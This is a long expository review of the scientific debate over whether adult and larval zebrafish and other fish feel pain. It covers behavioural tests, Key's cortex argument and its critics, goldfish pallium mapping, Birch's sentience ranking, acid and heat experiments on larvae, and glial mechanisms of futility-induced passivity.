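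The sceptics have not changed their minds. *Reasons to Be Skeptical about Sentience and Pain in Fishes* (Diggles, Arlinghaus and colleagues, 2024) argues that welfare rules need scientifically validated criteria and that doubt about fish pain is therefore sound. Its 20 authors include Rose, Key and Stevens.

### Mason and Lavery's test

Mason and Lavery turn the sceptics' main objection into a test that anyone can apply. They ask whether a response also occurs in systems that probably feel nothing. If it does, the response can't show that a fish feels pain. They use four kinds of comparison:

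- plants and single-celled organisms, which have no nervous system
- spinal cords that surgeons have disconnected from the brain
- decerebrate mammals and birds
- people who are unaware of a stimulus, because they are asleep or anaesthetised, because it appears too briefly, or because brain damage has left them with "blindsight", the ability to respond to things they report they can't see

Rats with severed spinal cords can learn to hold up a leg to avoid shocks to the foot, and they then learn faster with the other leg. Decerebrate cats can learn that one tone predicts a shock and another does not, then relearn when the tones are swapped. Even a mimosa plant, which folds its leaves when touched, reacts less to a lit match after it is sprayed with the local anaesthetic lidocaine.

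The table applies the test to the results above. Mason and Lavery discuss most of these types of evidence, but not the Lego experiment.

| Result in adult fish | Closest match in the comparison systems | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Trout rub, rock and breathe faster after acid | Decerebrate rats lick and bite an injury | No |
| Trout delay feeding | Hunger changes how much decerebrate rats eat | Probably not |
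| Morphine reduces the responses to acid | Morphine weakens tail withdrawal in rats with severed spinal cords | No |
| Injured trout stop avoiding a new object | Distressing images that people can't consciously see make them startle more | Doubtful |
| Goldfish weigh shocks against food | Hungry decerebrate rats take more sugar | No, according to Mason and Lavery |
| Zebrafish move to water with a painkiller | Single-celled organisms learn to avoid places where they received shocks | No |
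| Fish learn to avoid shocks | Severed spinal cords and decerebrate cats learn about shocks | No |
| Goldfish jump to change a warning light | None known | Possibly |

Two of these verdicts seem too harsh. Hunger can change feeding in decerebrate rats, so that effect doesn't require a forebrain. But the goldfish adjusted to both the strength of a shock and their own hunger in the same situation. None of Mason and Lavery's comparisons clearly involves weighing a harm against a reward in this way.

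The Lego experiment also only loosely resembles its match, in which an unseen image strengthens a startle. In the Lego experiment, an injury suppressed the trout's normal caution for hours. Decerebrate rats go straight back to grooming when a harmful stimulus stops. The effect on the trout lasted much longer, though the acid may have kept stimulating their nerves throughout.

The test assumes that decerebrate animals feel nothing, which most researchers accept but nobody can prove. A response that fails the test is poor evidence for pain, but it is not evidence against pain, because the same response may still come from pain in an animal that can feel. Intact rats lick their wounds just as decerebrate rats do, for example, and few people conclude that intact rats feel nothing.

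Mason and Lavery add that a long list of such responses is hardly better than one. That is right if an unfeeling animal would be just as likely to show them. But suppose a fish that feels pain would show a certain response 90% of the time and an unfeeling fish 60% of the time. Seeing the response would multiply the odds that the fish feels pain by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Four such responses, if independent, would multiply the odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5. Nobody knows the real percentages, and the trout's rubbing, rocking and slow feeding all followed the same injection, so they are far from independent. Still, several weak results from different kinds of experiment could together be stronger evidence than any one of them.

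### What could survive the test

The goldfish that jump to change the lights pass because they learn an arbitrary new action for the sake of its consequences, which psychologists call operant learning. The comparison systems can adjust responses they already have, such as lifting a leg, but there is little evidence that they can learn new actions in this way. Decerebrate rats, for example, failed to learn to climb onto a platform to get out of water. Fish clearly can learn new actions, since goldfish push levers for food and Siamese fighting fish swim through hoops for a chance to display to a rival.

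Whether this shows feeling depends on whether people can learn a new action from a reward or punishment that they never consciously feel. If they can't, Mason and Lavery say, at least some fish have already shown that they are sentient. The evidence from people is unclear. In one experiment, former opioid addicts pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they reported feeling nothing. In other experiments, people responded to rewards that appeared too briefly to see, but the researchers had usually told them what the task was.

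Intelligence alone does not show that a fish can feel pain. Cleaner wrasse can apparently recognise themselves in a mirror, and Mason and Lavery count this as strong evidence that the fish consciously see and sense their own movements. But it does not show that anything feels good or bad to them. People who can't feel pain can still see, so conscious sight does not require the ability to feel pain.

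A better experiment would train fish to report their own condition. Researchers have trained rats to press one lever when they feel the effects of a drug and another when they don't. Rats trained to recognise a drug that causes anxiety also chose the "drug" lever when they met a cat. Rats with arthritis were better than healthy ones at telling whether they had received aspirin, perhaps because they could feel the relief. Mason and Lavery propose similar tests for fish, with a penalty for wrong guesses and a third option for fish that are unsure.

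### How strong is the evidence for adults?

Behavioural evidence makes pain in adult fish a realistic possibility, and probably a likely one, but doesn't establish it. The Lego and goldfish experiments are hard to explain as local reflexes, but they are small and old, and were done on trout and goldfish. For adult zebrafish, the most relevant species here, there is good evidence that acid changes behaviour and that the fish learn to avoid shocks, but the only test of whether they will give something up for relief is unpublished. Ohnesorge and colleagues, who are fairly sympathetic to the idea of fish pain, say no single indicator is enough to show it.

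Many researchers are similarly unsure. Of the 43 responses to an article by Key that the journal *Animal Sentience* published, 83% took no firm position on whether fish feel pain. Mason and Lavery are also not convinced that the evidence is strong, but they treat the fish in their own laboratory as sentient. They suggest asking, where a practice might cause extreme pain, whether people are sure that the species isn't sentient. Nothing in the behaviour of adult fish would justify being sure that they aren't sentient, which is enough to support Birch's view that they are sentience candidates.

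## Does feeling require a cortex?

Since behaviour alone can't show whether fish feel pain, some researchers study fish brains for an answer. The outer part of a mammal's forebrain is mostly neocortex, a sheet of neurons arranged in six layers, and people seem to rely on parts of it to feel pain. Fish have no neocortex. Brian Key, a neuroscientist at the University of Queensland, argues that they have nothing equivalent either, and so can't feel anything.

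### Key's argument

Key has revised his argument over the years, but it has three basic premises:

1. Human pain depends on certain structures in the cerebral cortex.
2. Those structures perform a computation that an animal needs in order to feel.
3. Fish have neither the structures nor an equivalent.

If all three are true, fish feel no pain, however they behave.

In *Fish and Microchips*, the philosopher Matthias Michel lists the brain structures that seem to matter most for pain in people: the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and two somatosensory areas, which map the surface of the body. Activity in the insula, for example, rises with the intensity of pain.

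In *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*, Key (2015) names five features of the cortex that he thinks feeling requires. The cortex has separate areas for different senses. Many of these areas contain maps, in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring points on the skin or in the field of view. Its layers keep different inputs apart, and tiny columns of 80 to 100 neurons run across the layers, each processing a small part of a stimulus. Strong connections also carry signals back and forth between areas. When researchers use magnetic pulses to disrupt the signals returning to the first visual area, people can become unaware of an image in front of them.

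Key adds in *Why fish do not feel pain* (2016) that vertebrates tend to use the same structures for the same jobs. From fish to humans, they use the optic tectum, a layered part of the midbrain, to turn towards things they see, and rhythm-making circuits in the spinal cord to move. He expects feeling to follow the same pattern.

More recently Key has tried to describe the computation itself. In *A First Principles Approach to Subjective Experience*, Key, Zalucki and Brown (2022) begin with a smoke alarm, which turns smoke into noise but has nothing that tracks what its circuit is doing. They then add a second circuit, called a forward model, which receives the same signal from the smoke detector and predicts whether the alarm will sound. A comparator measures the error and sends it back to the forward model, so the predictions improve. According to Key and colleagues, once the forward model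 predicts well, the system has a minimal, unconscious awareness of its own processing.

Key and colleagues think feeling needs at least two forward models, one above the other. The lower model predicts the output of the pathway that handles a harmful stimulus. The upper model predicts the lower model's prediction, using information from elsewhere in the brain, and broadcasts the result widely. Suppose the pathway's output is 10, the lower model predicts 8 and the upper model predicts 7. The lower model then has an error of 2 to correct, and the upper model has an error of 1. They think that in people one of the somatosensory areas contains the lower model, the back of the insula contains the upper one, and the front of the insula makes the comparisons. They consider this arrangement necessary for feeling but not sufficient.

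The version of the argument in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, by Key and his co-authors, no longer depends on a cortex. They say the burden of proof for claiming that feeling requires a cortex would be extremely high, so they require only the right circuitry.

The argument is weakest where it moves from forward models to feeling. Key and colleagues define awareness as an ability to predict one's own internal processing, then argue that nothing can feel without it. Someone who thinks an animal could feel pain without any model of its own processing has little reason to accept that definition.

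### Does human pain depend on the cortex?

In *Where is pain in the brain?*, Marshall Devor disputes the first premise. Removing the two somatosensory areas does not abolish pain in people, though it may make the pain stronger or weaker. Stimulating the cortical areas associated with pain rarely causes pain, and epileptic seizures almost never begin with it. This is good evidence that the somatosensory areas are not essential to pain, but weaker evidence that the cortex as a whole is not, since several cortical areas might contribute to pain and compensate for one another's loss.

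Midbrain theories hold that feeling does not require a cortex. The midbrain lies at the top of the brainstem, beneath the forebrain, and all vertebrates have one. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argues that it combines information about an animal's surroundings, its body's needs and its possible next actions, and that this is enough for a simple kind of experience. Jaak Panksepp, another neuroscientist, thought that circuits below the cortex also produce basic emotions. In his reply to Key, Merker accuses him of committing too early to a theory that considers only the cortex.

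The most striking evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, who are born with little or no cerebral cortex. Most die early or remain in a vegetative state, but a few respond to sounds, fix their eyes on objects and follow them. If these children are conscious, consciousness doesn't require a cortex. But Michel points out that nobody has measured precisely how much cortex the responsive children still had. Their behaviour also may not show consciousness, since monkeys without a visual cortex and people with blindsight can still move their eyes to a target.

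Key's best evidence against pain arising in the midbrain comes from rats. Decerebrate rats still shake and lick a paw after researchers inject it with dilute formalin. Morphine reduces the licking only if the forebrain is connected. Key concludes that the pain morphine relieves arises in the forebrain. But morphine might cause the forebrain to send signals that suppress reflexes lower in the nervous system, in which case the experiment would be weak evidence about where pain arises.

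The disagreement is partly about what counts as pain. Derbyshire (2016), in *Fish lack the brains and the psychology for pain*, sides with Key but allows that circuits below the cortex might give fish an immediate, raw sort of "pain". He thinks an animal needs a cortex to know explicitly that it is in pain. The raw sort would meet Birch's definition of sentience if it felt bad.

If the midbrain theories are right, fish have most of what they need to have experiences. Some researchers locate experience in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain whose layers contain a map of the surroundings. Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt, for example, propose that it gives fish a conscious picture of the world. If they are right, that would be evidence that fish see consciously, but not that they feel pain.

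Key accepts that the midbrains of some fish have layers and column-like units, but says they lack the feedback connections he considers essential. He also notes that fish still startle after researchers remove the tectum, and concludes that the tectum has no special circuitry for pain. That conclusion doesn't follow, because Key also argues that fish can startle without feeling anything. If so, a startle that survives without the tectum can't show whether the tectum has a role in feeling.

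### Could different tissue do the same job?

Even if people need a cortex to feel pain, fish might feel it without one. Shriver (2016) agrees with Key that certain cortical areas are necessary for pain in people, in the weak sense that interfering with them impairs parts of the experience. But Key's second premise requires a much stronger claim, that no animal could feel pain without these areas or something very like them. Bats fly without the feathers that birds need, and Manzotti argues that what is necessary in mammals likewise need not be necessary in every organism.

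Multiple realisation is philosophers' term for the idea that different physical parts can do the same job. Michel found arguments based on this idea in eight of the forty commentaries on Key's 2016 article. For instance, Seth (2016) objects in *Why fish pain cannot and should not be ruled out* that consciousness outside mammals may depend on different mechanisms.

Birds are a test case because their pallium lacks the neat layers of a neocortex, yet some birds rival primates in intelligence. Key accepts that birds seem to have the brain structures needed for feeling, because separate regions of their pallium act like the layers of a cortex and columns of neurons appear to work across them. So he agrees that feeling doesn't require layers that look like a mammal's. But no one can use birds to prove that pain has more than one physical basis without already knowing that birds feel pain.

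Michel thinks this problem defeats the reply. His main example is a nineteenth-century experiment on decapitated frogs. When a physiologist put acid on a frog's thigh, the frog wiped it with the foot on that side. If the physiologist had amputated that foot, the frog tried with the stump, paused, and then used its other foot. If pain can arise in unfamiliar ways, perhaps it arises in a frog's spinal cord.

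Anyone who wants to say that fish feel but headless frogs don't needs a rule, such as "only animals with brains can feel". To test that rule, researchers would have to know which animals feel, which is what they were trying to find out. Michel concludes that the argument from multiple realisation can't settle the debate and that people who want to believe only what the evidence supports should remain agnostic.

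His objection weakens Key's argument just as much. Researchers would again have to know which animals feel to test the claim that all of those animals have a cortex or an equivalent. Key's comparison with vision and movement has the same problem, because biologists can check whether a fish turns towards a light after losing its tectum but have no such check for feeling.

Michel sees one way to settle whether fish feel pain. If someone defined pain by what it does in the brain, researchers could look for that function in fish. Key's forward models are a step in this direction, but they would only be a requirement for feeling, so finding them in fish wouldn't prove that fish feel.

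### What do fish have instead of a neocortex?

Key's third premise is the easiest to test, and new evidence has weakened it. The fish pallium is hard to compare with a mammal's because in ray-finned fish, such as zebrafish, the walls of the embryonic forebrain fold outwards rather than inwards, so corresponding parts may end up in different places. Most researchers agree that one region, Dl, contains a counterpart of the hippocampus, which mammals use for memory and navigation. Another, Dm, seems to correspond at least partly to the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. Researchers disagree about whether any part of the fish pallium corresponds to the neocortex.

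In 2015 Key wrote that the fish pallium processes sensory information diffusely, without separate mapped areas. In *Sensory maps in the telencephalic pallium of goldfish*, Ocaña, Gómez and colleagues (2026) found such areas. They applied a voltage-sensitive dye to the exposed pallium of adult goldfish and filmed the pallium while they touched the fish, played sounds, flashed lights or gave them different tastes. Touch and sound activated overlapping parts of Dm, taste activated another part of Dm, and light activated a part of Dl.

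The touch area contained a map of the body. As the researchers touched points nearer the tail, the centre of activity moved steadily away from the midline of the brain. The correlation between the two positions was 0.87, so the point of contact accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in where the activity appeared. Sounds of different pitch also activated different places.

One result bears more directly on pain. When Ocaña and colleagues gave four goldfish electric shocks of increasing strength, the touch area responded to all of them, but a second area further forward responded only to the stronger ones. They suggest this second area may help mark a stimulus as important or unpleasant. But the area could also respond to any very strong touch, and shocks are as hard to interpret here as in the goldfish feeding experiment.

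These maps remove one of Key's main reasons for thinking that fish can't feel, but they don't show all the features he thinks feeling requires. The touch area has some layer-like arrangements of cells, though nothing like the six layers of a neocortex, and nobody seems to have found cortical columns there. It is also unclear whether fish have the stacked forward models that Key now emphasises. The ZAPBench larva adjusted its effort when each swim began to carry it further. A forward model of its own swimming could explain that, but so could simpler feedback, and neither would show that the fish models its response to harm.

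### The loop between the pallium and the preglomerular complex

In mammals, most sensory signals except smell reach the cortex through the thalamus, a relay deep in the forebrain, and the cortex sends many signals back. Fish use a different relay, the preglomerular complex. *Hierarchical sensory processing in zebrafish thalamocortical-like circuits* (Trinh, Ostenrath and colleagues) examines how it carries sensory information to the zebrafish pallium. Norwegian SciTech News' *The other road to a mind* (2026) reports that the forebrain first sorts signals by sense and then combines them, much as a mammal's cortex does.

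The 2026 conference abstract *Recurrent Networks Across Inter- and Intra- Regions* describes long-range loops in which signals can travel from the preglomerular complex to the pallium and back. The researchers suggest that these loops might be homologous to those between the thalamus and cortex in mammals, meaning that fish and mammals inherited them from a common ancestor. In *Investigating neural architecture and connectivity in the larval zebrafish forebrain*, Koç (2026) is examining the same connections in a seven-day-old larva, and preliminary results suggest that they do more than relay sensory signals.

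Fish and mammals may well have evolved similar circuits separately, since most cells of the fish preglomerular complex come from the embryonic midbrain, while the thalamus develops from the forebrain. Separate origins would matter little for feeling if the circuits perform the same function.

The loop is most relevant to recurrent processing theory, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed to explain conscious vision. According to this theory, signals can pass from the eye through the visual areas and guide behaviour without awareness. A person becomes aware of an image when later areas send signals back to earlier ones and activity circulates between them. The theory would give little reason to expect awareness in the fish pallium if it had no return connections, but the new finding removes that objection.

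But a loop on a wiring diagram is weak evidence of feeling, because loops are common in circuits that few people would call conscious, such as the hindbrain neurons that command movement and the circuit that holds the eyes still. The diagram also doesn't show how strong the returning signals are, when they arrive or what information they carry. The pallium might use this connection just to turn incoming signals up or down. Lamme's theory mainly concerns feedback between areas of the cortex, whereas this loop connects the pallium to a relay.

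Key and colleagues add that feedback matters only if it helps perform a function that feeling requires. Researchers could learn more by silencing the feedback path in a living fish and seeing which abilities the fish loses. To connect the result to awareness, they would need a task that people can't do unconsciously, and a fish could attempt very few of those.

### Where fish fall in Birch's ranking

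Since no theory is agreed on, Birch asks which theories policymakers should take seriously. He ranks five positions by how many animals they include. The last column of the table shows how each one applies to adult fish.

| What sentience requires | Supporters include | Are adult fish sentient? |
|---|---|---|
| Brain mechanisms found only in primates, such as parts of the prefrontal cortex | Edmund Rolls | No |
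| A mammal's neocortex | John Eccles, Stuart Hameroff | No |
| A neocortex, or another structure that does similar work | Stanislas Dehaene, Hakwan Lau, Lamme | Only if the pallium or another structure does that work |
| A vertebrate midbrain | Merker and Panksepp (also compatible with the next position) | Probably |
| A midbrain, or another structure that does similar work | Feinberg and Mallatt, Andrew Barron and Colin Klein | Probably |

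Birch tentatively puts Key with those who require a mammal's neocortex. That seems wrong, since Key accepts birds and allows for equivalent structures. He fits better in the middle row, as someone who thinks the fish pallium doesn't qualify. The goldfish maps and the preglomerular loop also matter most in that row, because they are irrelevant if feeling requires a neocortex and unnecessary if a midbrain is enough.

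Birch doesn't give the positions probabilities, but a rough calculation shows how they combine. Suppose someone gives each position a 20% chance, counts fish as sentient under both midbrain positions, and gives them an even chance under the middle one. The probability that fish are sentient is then:

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5

A sceptic might give the two midbrain positions 5% each and the middle position 50%, with a 10% chance that fish meet its standard. The total probability that fish feel would still be 15%. To get close to zero, a person would have to be very confident both that the midbrain isn't enough and that fish have no equivalent of a cortex. Birch said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he wouldn't give any single theory more than a 50% chance of being right.

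The ranking does exclude some possibilities. Birch leaves out the view that a spinal cord can feel by itself, so he doesn't count headless frogs as candidates for sentience. He also sees no reason to look for sentience in the cerebellum, although the human cerebellum has 69 billion neurons and the cortex has 16 billion. People born without a cerebellum have trouble controlling their movements but can develop normal mental abilities. Michel could reply that this evidence comes from people and might not apply to frogs. But Birch doesn't require proof, only enough evidence for a view to affect a serious decision.

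The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which a group of scientists and philosophers launched in April 2024, takes a similar approach. It finds strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates, including fish, and many invertebrates, including insects. It calls it irresponsible to ignore that possibility in decisions that affect an animal. Birch was one of the declaration's organisers, so its agreement with his book isn't independent support. The declaration also covers conscious experience in general, which might include visual experience in an animal that can't feel pain or pleasure.

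## Do larvae feel anything?

Most of the evidence on pain in fish comes from adults, but Fish Fire&Wire is mapping the brain of a six-day-old larva. An adult zebrafish has about a hundred times as many neurons and far more experience. Experiments show fairly clearly that larvae detect harmful stimuli, but there is much less evidence that those stimuli feel bad to them.

### Why Birch stops at adults

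Birch counts all adult vertebrates as sentience candidates, but larval and juvenile fish only as investigation priorities. His case for adult fish depends mainly on theories that place feeling in the midbrain. Adult fish have the regions those theories require, and goldfish seemed to make flexible decisions in the experiment where they weighed shocks against food. There is hardly any behavioural evidence on lampreys, so Birch counts adult lampreys as candidates on their anatomy alone.

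Birch is unsure about larvae because nobody knows much about when the relevant midbrain circuits begin to work, and the age will differ between species. Still, he notes that experimenters have found many of the adult pain-related behaviours in five-day-old zebrafish, and he suspects that the European rule that leaves younger fish unprotected is a mistake. He also doesn't treat the larva's small brain as evidence against feeling, since he thinks the organisation of neurons matters much more than their number.

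Birch arguably ranks larvae lower than his own standards imply. He proposes that lab-grown human brain tissue should count as a candidate if it has a working brainstem, including the midbrain, that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. He doesn't apply this rule to fish, but a week-old larva seems to meet it. Its midbrain helps it aim at prey, and at night it enters a sleep-like state in which it is harder to rouse. If a working brainstem is enough for tissue in a dish, it should presumably be enough for a whole animal that also hunts and escapes. Birch could reply that a larva's midbrain may not yet do everything an adult's does, but his rule doesn't require that.

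### What a larva can do, day by day

Age matters because zebrafish change so quickly. The table gives approximate ages, which vary with temperature and between laboratories.

| Days after fertilisation | Ability |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Several types of nociceptor are present |
| 3–4 | Slow swimming, fast escapes and J-shaped turns towards prey |
| 4–6 | A burst of movement when the lights go out |
| 5 | Habituation to a repeated stimulus, and responses to acid and heat |
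| 5–7 | Hunting for food, sleep-like rest at night, some associative learning, and giving up when swimming fails |
| 9–10 | First gatherings in groups |
| 10–15 | Passivity after electric shocks that the fish can't escape |
| 21–28 | Social behaviour developed enough for laboratory tests |

*Disruption of grin2B, an ASD-associated gene, produces social deficits in zebrafish* reports both the response to darkness and the social tests. Fish with an altered grin2B, a gene linked to autism, reacted normally to darkness in their first week but were less social at three to four weeks. An emulation of a six-day-old brain would therefore lack much of what a zebrafish later does, including shoaling.

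The evidence on learning is mixed. Researchers have trained larvae about a week old to flick their tails to one side to switch off a heating laser. But one research group that compared fish of different ages found reliable learning only from about the third week.

### Acid in the water

The largest experiments come from Lynne Sneddon's laboratory in Liverpool. In *Reduction in activity by noxious chemical stimulation is ameliorated by immersion*, Lopez-Luna, Al-Jubouri and colleagues (2017) put five-day-old larvae into small wells, 25 at a time, and filmed them for ten minutes. They then added acid to the water through a hidden tube and filmed for another ten. Each treatment used 18 batches, or 450 larvae. One control group received plain tank water through the tube, and another was left alone.

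| Added to the water | pH | Time spent swimming |
|---|---|---|
| Plain tank water | 7.2 | No clear change |
| 0.01% acetic acid | 3.6 | Rose |
| 0.1% acetic acid | 3.3 | Fell |
| 0.25% acetic acid | 3.1 | Fell |
| 0.1% citric acid | 3.1 | Rose |
| 1% citric acid | 2.8 | Rose, but no more than in the controls |
| 5% citric acid | 2.6 | Rose |

The researchers then tested painkillers by keeping larvae in a solution of each drug for half an hour before adding 0.1% acetic acid. Aspirin at 2.5 mg/L, lidocaine at 5 mg/L and morphine at 48 mg/L all prevented the drop in activity. Lower doses of aspirin and lidocaine did not, and neither did flunixin, an anti-inflammatory drug, at either dose. Larvae given the low dose of morphine became more active.

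Adult zebrafish also become less active after an injection of acetic acid, so Lopez-Luna and colleagues concluded that larvae respond much as adults do. The experiment was far larger than the trout experiments, but the 25 larvae in each batch shared water, so the effective sample size may be closer to 18 batches than to 450 fish.

Fourteen sceptics, several of whom had also disputed the trout work, objected to the whole method in *Responses of larval zebrafish to low pH immersion assay*. Diggles, Arlinghaus and colleagues pointed out that water below pH 4 damages a fish's gills and upsets the balance of salts in its body, so a larva might swim less because it was ill or short of oxygen. They also asked why larvae swam more in the most acidic water, which should have done the most harm. Citric acid strongly stimulates a zebrafish's sense of taste, so the fish may have been responding to flavour.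 They argued that Lopez-Luna and colleagues had assumed, but not shown, that the acid activated nociceptors.

Sneddon and nine colleagues replied that ten minutes was too short for the salt balance to fail and that painkillers wouldn't repair it anyway. They published new measurements showing that the drugs hardly changed the water. However, the same measurements show that 0.1% acetic acid used up all the water's alkalinity, its capacity to neutralise acid.

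The effect of the painkillers counts against the idea that the larvae were simply ill. It is weaker evidence against a response to taste or smell, because lidocaine blocks electrical signals in all kinds of nerves. It is still unclear why the two acids had opposite effects. One possible explanation is that acetic acid passes through cell membranes more easily than citric acid and so reaches nerve endings that citric acid doesn't.

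The most convincing reply is an experiment with heat, which doesn't make the water acidic. In *Impact of analgesic drugs on the behavioural responses of larval zebrafish*, Lopez-Luna, Al-Jubouri and Al-Nuaimy (2017) exposed larvae to hot and cold water. Sneddon's group reported that the larvae became less active in the heat and that the same painkillers reduced this effect. Gill damage from acid can't explain that result, so the response to heat is probably nociception.

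### The argument moves to *Animal Sentience*

The dispute continued the next year in the journal *Animal Sentience*. In *Fish sentience denial*, Sneddon, Lopez-Luna and colleagues (2018) accused the critics of misunderstanding the experiment and rejecting precaution. Diggles and Browman (2018) replied in *Denialism and muddying the water or organized skepticism and clarity* that the article added "nothing substantive". Birch thinks the label "sentience denier" is too divisive where there is real uncertainty.

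The two sides disagreed less about larvae than their language suggests. Sneddon and colleagues said it would take further studies to find out whether five-day-old larvae meet all their criteria for pain. In the original paper, Lopez-Luna and colleagues had identified gaps in the evidence on what the larval brain does during a potentially painful event and whether larvae can learn to avoid one.

The study also aimed to get laboratories to use larvae instead of adults in pain research, partly because the law doesn't protect larvae that young. But larvae are useful substitutes only if they respond like adults, and the more alike they are, the weaker the reason for treating them differently. In *Degrees of sentience*, Birch (2018) found it reasonable both to protect larvae if they are sentient and to use them in place of adults if they have nociception. He argued that these positions are compatible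 only if animals receive protection in proportion to their degree of sentience.

### Fear before acid

If a larva's response to acid depends on what else is happening to it, its brain may be regulating the response. Mammals, for example, feel less pain during an emergency because the brain sends signals down the spinal cord that suppress it. Lopez-Luna, Al-Jubouri and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of stress, fear and anxiety on the nociceptive responses*, looked for something similar in five-day-old larvae. They took some out of the water for a minute and exposed others to a substance from injured fish skin, which warns of predators. Both treatments made larvae less active. When the researchers added acid afterwards, neither group showed a significant change in activity.

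The researchers interpret this as stress suppressing the response to acid. But stress and acid each reduced activity on their own, so if stress suppressed the response to acid, the reduction from stress should have remained. The two together seemed to have no effect. The researchers analysed only ten batches per treatment, so they could easily have missed a real change.

The paper's results are also inconsistent. Acid reduced swimming speed according to the abstract, but increased it according to the results section. For acid alone, the paper's table pairs a Z score of −1.48 for activity with a P value of 0.0014, but that score corresponds to a P value of about 0.14, which would not be significant. The study is therefore weak evidence that larvae can suppress pain.

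Its result with diazepam, an anti-anxiety drug, is more useful. Larvae given diazepam did not slow down when they met the alarm substance. Birch counts a similar result in crayfish as relevant evidence of sentience. After electrical stress, crayfish avoided the bright arms of a maze, and an anti-anxiety drug made them willing to explore again. But the crayfish experiment measured where the animals chose to go, while the larval one measured only how much the fish moved.

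### Heat, mustard oil and formalin

Other laboratories have found that larvae respond to many harmful stimuli. Curtright, Rosser and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling Nociception in Zebrafish*, found that larvae avoid places that are too hot or too cold, and avoid them more as the temperature becomes more extreme. They think this probably requires circuits above the spinal cord. Ohnesorge and colleagues put the threshold for harmful heat at about 34°C and report that a small dose of the irritant in mustard oil makes larvae more sensitive to temperature. Capsaicin, which makes chillies hot, had no effect on larvae even at high doses, probably because their version of the receptor lacks the part that binds it.

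The direction of the response varies, as it did with the two acids. In *Respiratory depression and analgesia by opioid drugs in freely behaving larval zebrafish* (2021), formalin made larvae swim faster for the first three minutes, and the opioid fentanyl reduced this effect. Fentanyl also depresses breathing, so it may have reduced the effect partly by slowing the nervous system in general. In *Behavioural responses of fish larvae modulated by analgesic drugs* (2017), five-day-old larvae became less active in diluted soda water. Mild irritants may make larvae flee and stronger ones may make them keep still, but unless researchers predict the direction in advance, either result will seem to confirm nociception.

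Some evidence does connect these responses to the brain. Ohnesorge and colleagues describe an experiment in which irritants activated oxytocin neurons in the larval hypothalamus, and activating those neurons directly was enough to produce the defensive movements. Signals from irritants therefore reach well beyond the spinal cord, but this doesn't show that larvae feel anything unpleasant, because the hypothalamus also controls many bodily processes that people never notice.

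### How larvae do on the tests for adults

Birch and his colleagues drew up eight criteria for judging whether an animal feels pain, as part of a UK government-commissioned review of octopuses and crabs. In their view, meeting any one of the criteria makes pain more likely but doesn't prove it. Here is how the criteria apply to zebrafish in their first week or so.

| Criterion | Evidence from larvae |
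|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Strong |
| Brain regions that combine different senses | Good: the optic tectum responds to sights, sounds and water flow |
| Pathways from nociceptors to such regions | Partial: irritants activate the hypothalamus |
| Painkillers or similar drugs change the response | Fairly good, for acid, heat and shocks |
| Weighing harm against reward | No clear test |
| Tending or guarding an injury | No clear test |
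| Learning beyond the simplest conditioning | Mixed |
| Seeking a painkiller when injured | No clear test |

Most of the empty cells in the table reflect missing research rather than failed tests, but the best-supported criteria are the ones closest to plain nociception. The evidence is weaker still by Mason and Lavery's test, which no result from larvae clearly passes. For example, larvae can learn to flick their tails to stop a hot laser, but this resembles the leg-lifting that rats with severed spinal cords can learn.

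### Giving up

The larval behaviour that looks most like an emotion is futility-induced passivity, which occurs without injury. If an experimenter changes a virtual scene so that swimming no longer affects the moving stripes, a larva at first swims harder and then stops.

*Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior* (Mu et al., 2019) explains much of how failed swimming leads larvae to stop swimming. Larvae became passive after tens of seconds of failed swimming and stayed passive for about as long. Noradrenaline neurons in the hindbrain fired when swims failed, and calcium built up in nearby astroglia as the failures continued. By destroying some of these cells and artificially activating others, the researchers showed that the neurons activate the astroglia, which then suppress swimming.

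*Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* (2025) explains the next steps. The researchers held larvae in agarose with their tails free and switched repeatedly between stripes that responded to swimming and stripes that didn't. Noradrenaline quickly excited swimming and more slowly suppressed it. The suppression worked through the astroglia, which released ATP, a molecule that cells also use for energy. Outside the cells, the ATP turned into adenosine, which acted on hindbrain neurons to stop the swimming.

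The astroglia behave like a leaky counter. Suppose each failed swim adds 1 to the count, a tenth of the count drains away between swims, and the fish stops when it reaches 5. These numbers are invented, but they show how the process works:

1, 1.9, 2.7, 3.4, 4.1, 4.7, 5.2

The fish would give up on the seventh failure. If only one swim in three failed, the count would never rise above about 3.7 and the fish would keep swimming.

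A counter like this saves a larva energy by making it rest when it can't make progress against a current, then try again later. A few lines of code could produce the same behaviour, and nobody would think the program was discouraged.

The case for an emotional state comes largely from experiments with ketamine, an anaesthetic that can also relieve depression quickly in people. Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Ketamine induces plasticity in a norepinephrine-astroglial circuit to promote behavioral perseverance*, briefly exposed larvae to the drug and then washed it out. Afterwards, the fish persisted longer when swimming failed. The researchers also found that astroglia in the cortex of mice become active when the animals struggle uselessly while hung by the tail, a standard test for antidepressants.

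This is good evidence that fish and mice share part of a mechanism for dealing with failure, but much weaker evidence that larvae have moods. Ketamine overactivated the larval circuit during exposure and left it less sensitive to failure afterwards, which would explain the extra persistence whether or not the fish felt anything. Researchers also disagree about whether a mouse that stops struggling is in despair or just saving energy.

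Energy saving is the better-supported explanation of what the behaviour is for, but it doesn't rule out feeling. Tiredness also makes people save energy, and it is unpleasant. Researchers could check whether larvae avoid a place where their swimming has failed. If they do, failure has changed what they prefer, not only how much they swim.

Older larvae show something closer to helplessness in mammals. *Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health* (2022) describes an experiment in which fish 10–15 days old stopped moving after shocks they couldn't escape, while activity rose in the ventral habenula, a small region that in mammals responds to disappointment and punishment. *Neuromodulation and Behavioral Flexibility in Larval Zebrafish* (2021) reports that activating this region, or silencing serotonin neurons in the raphe, slowed the fish. The shocks were at least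 harmful, but the shocked fish were several days older than the one in the connectome.

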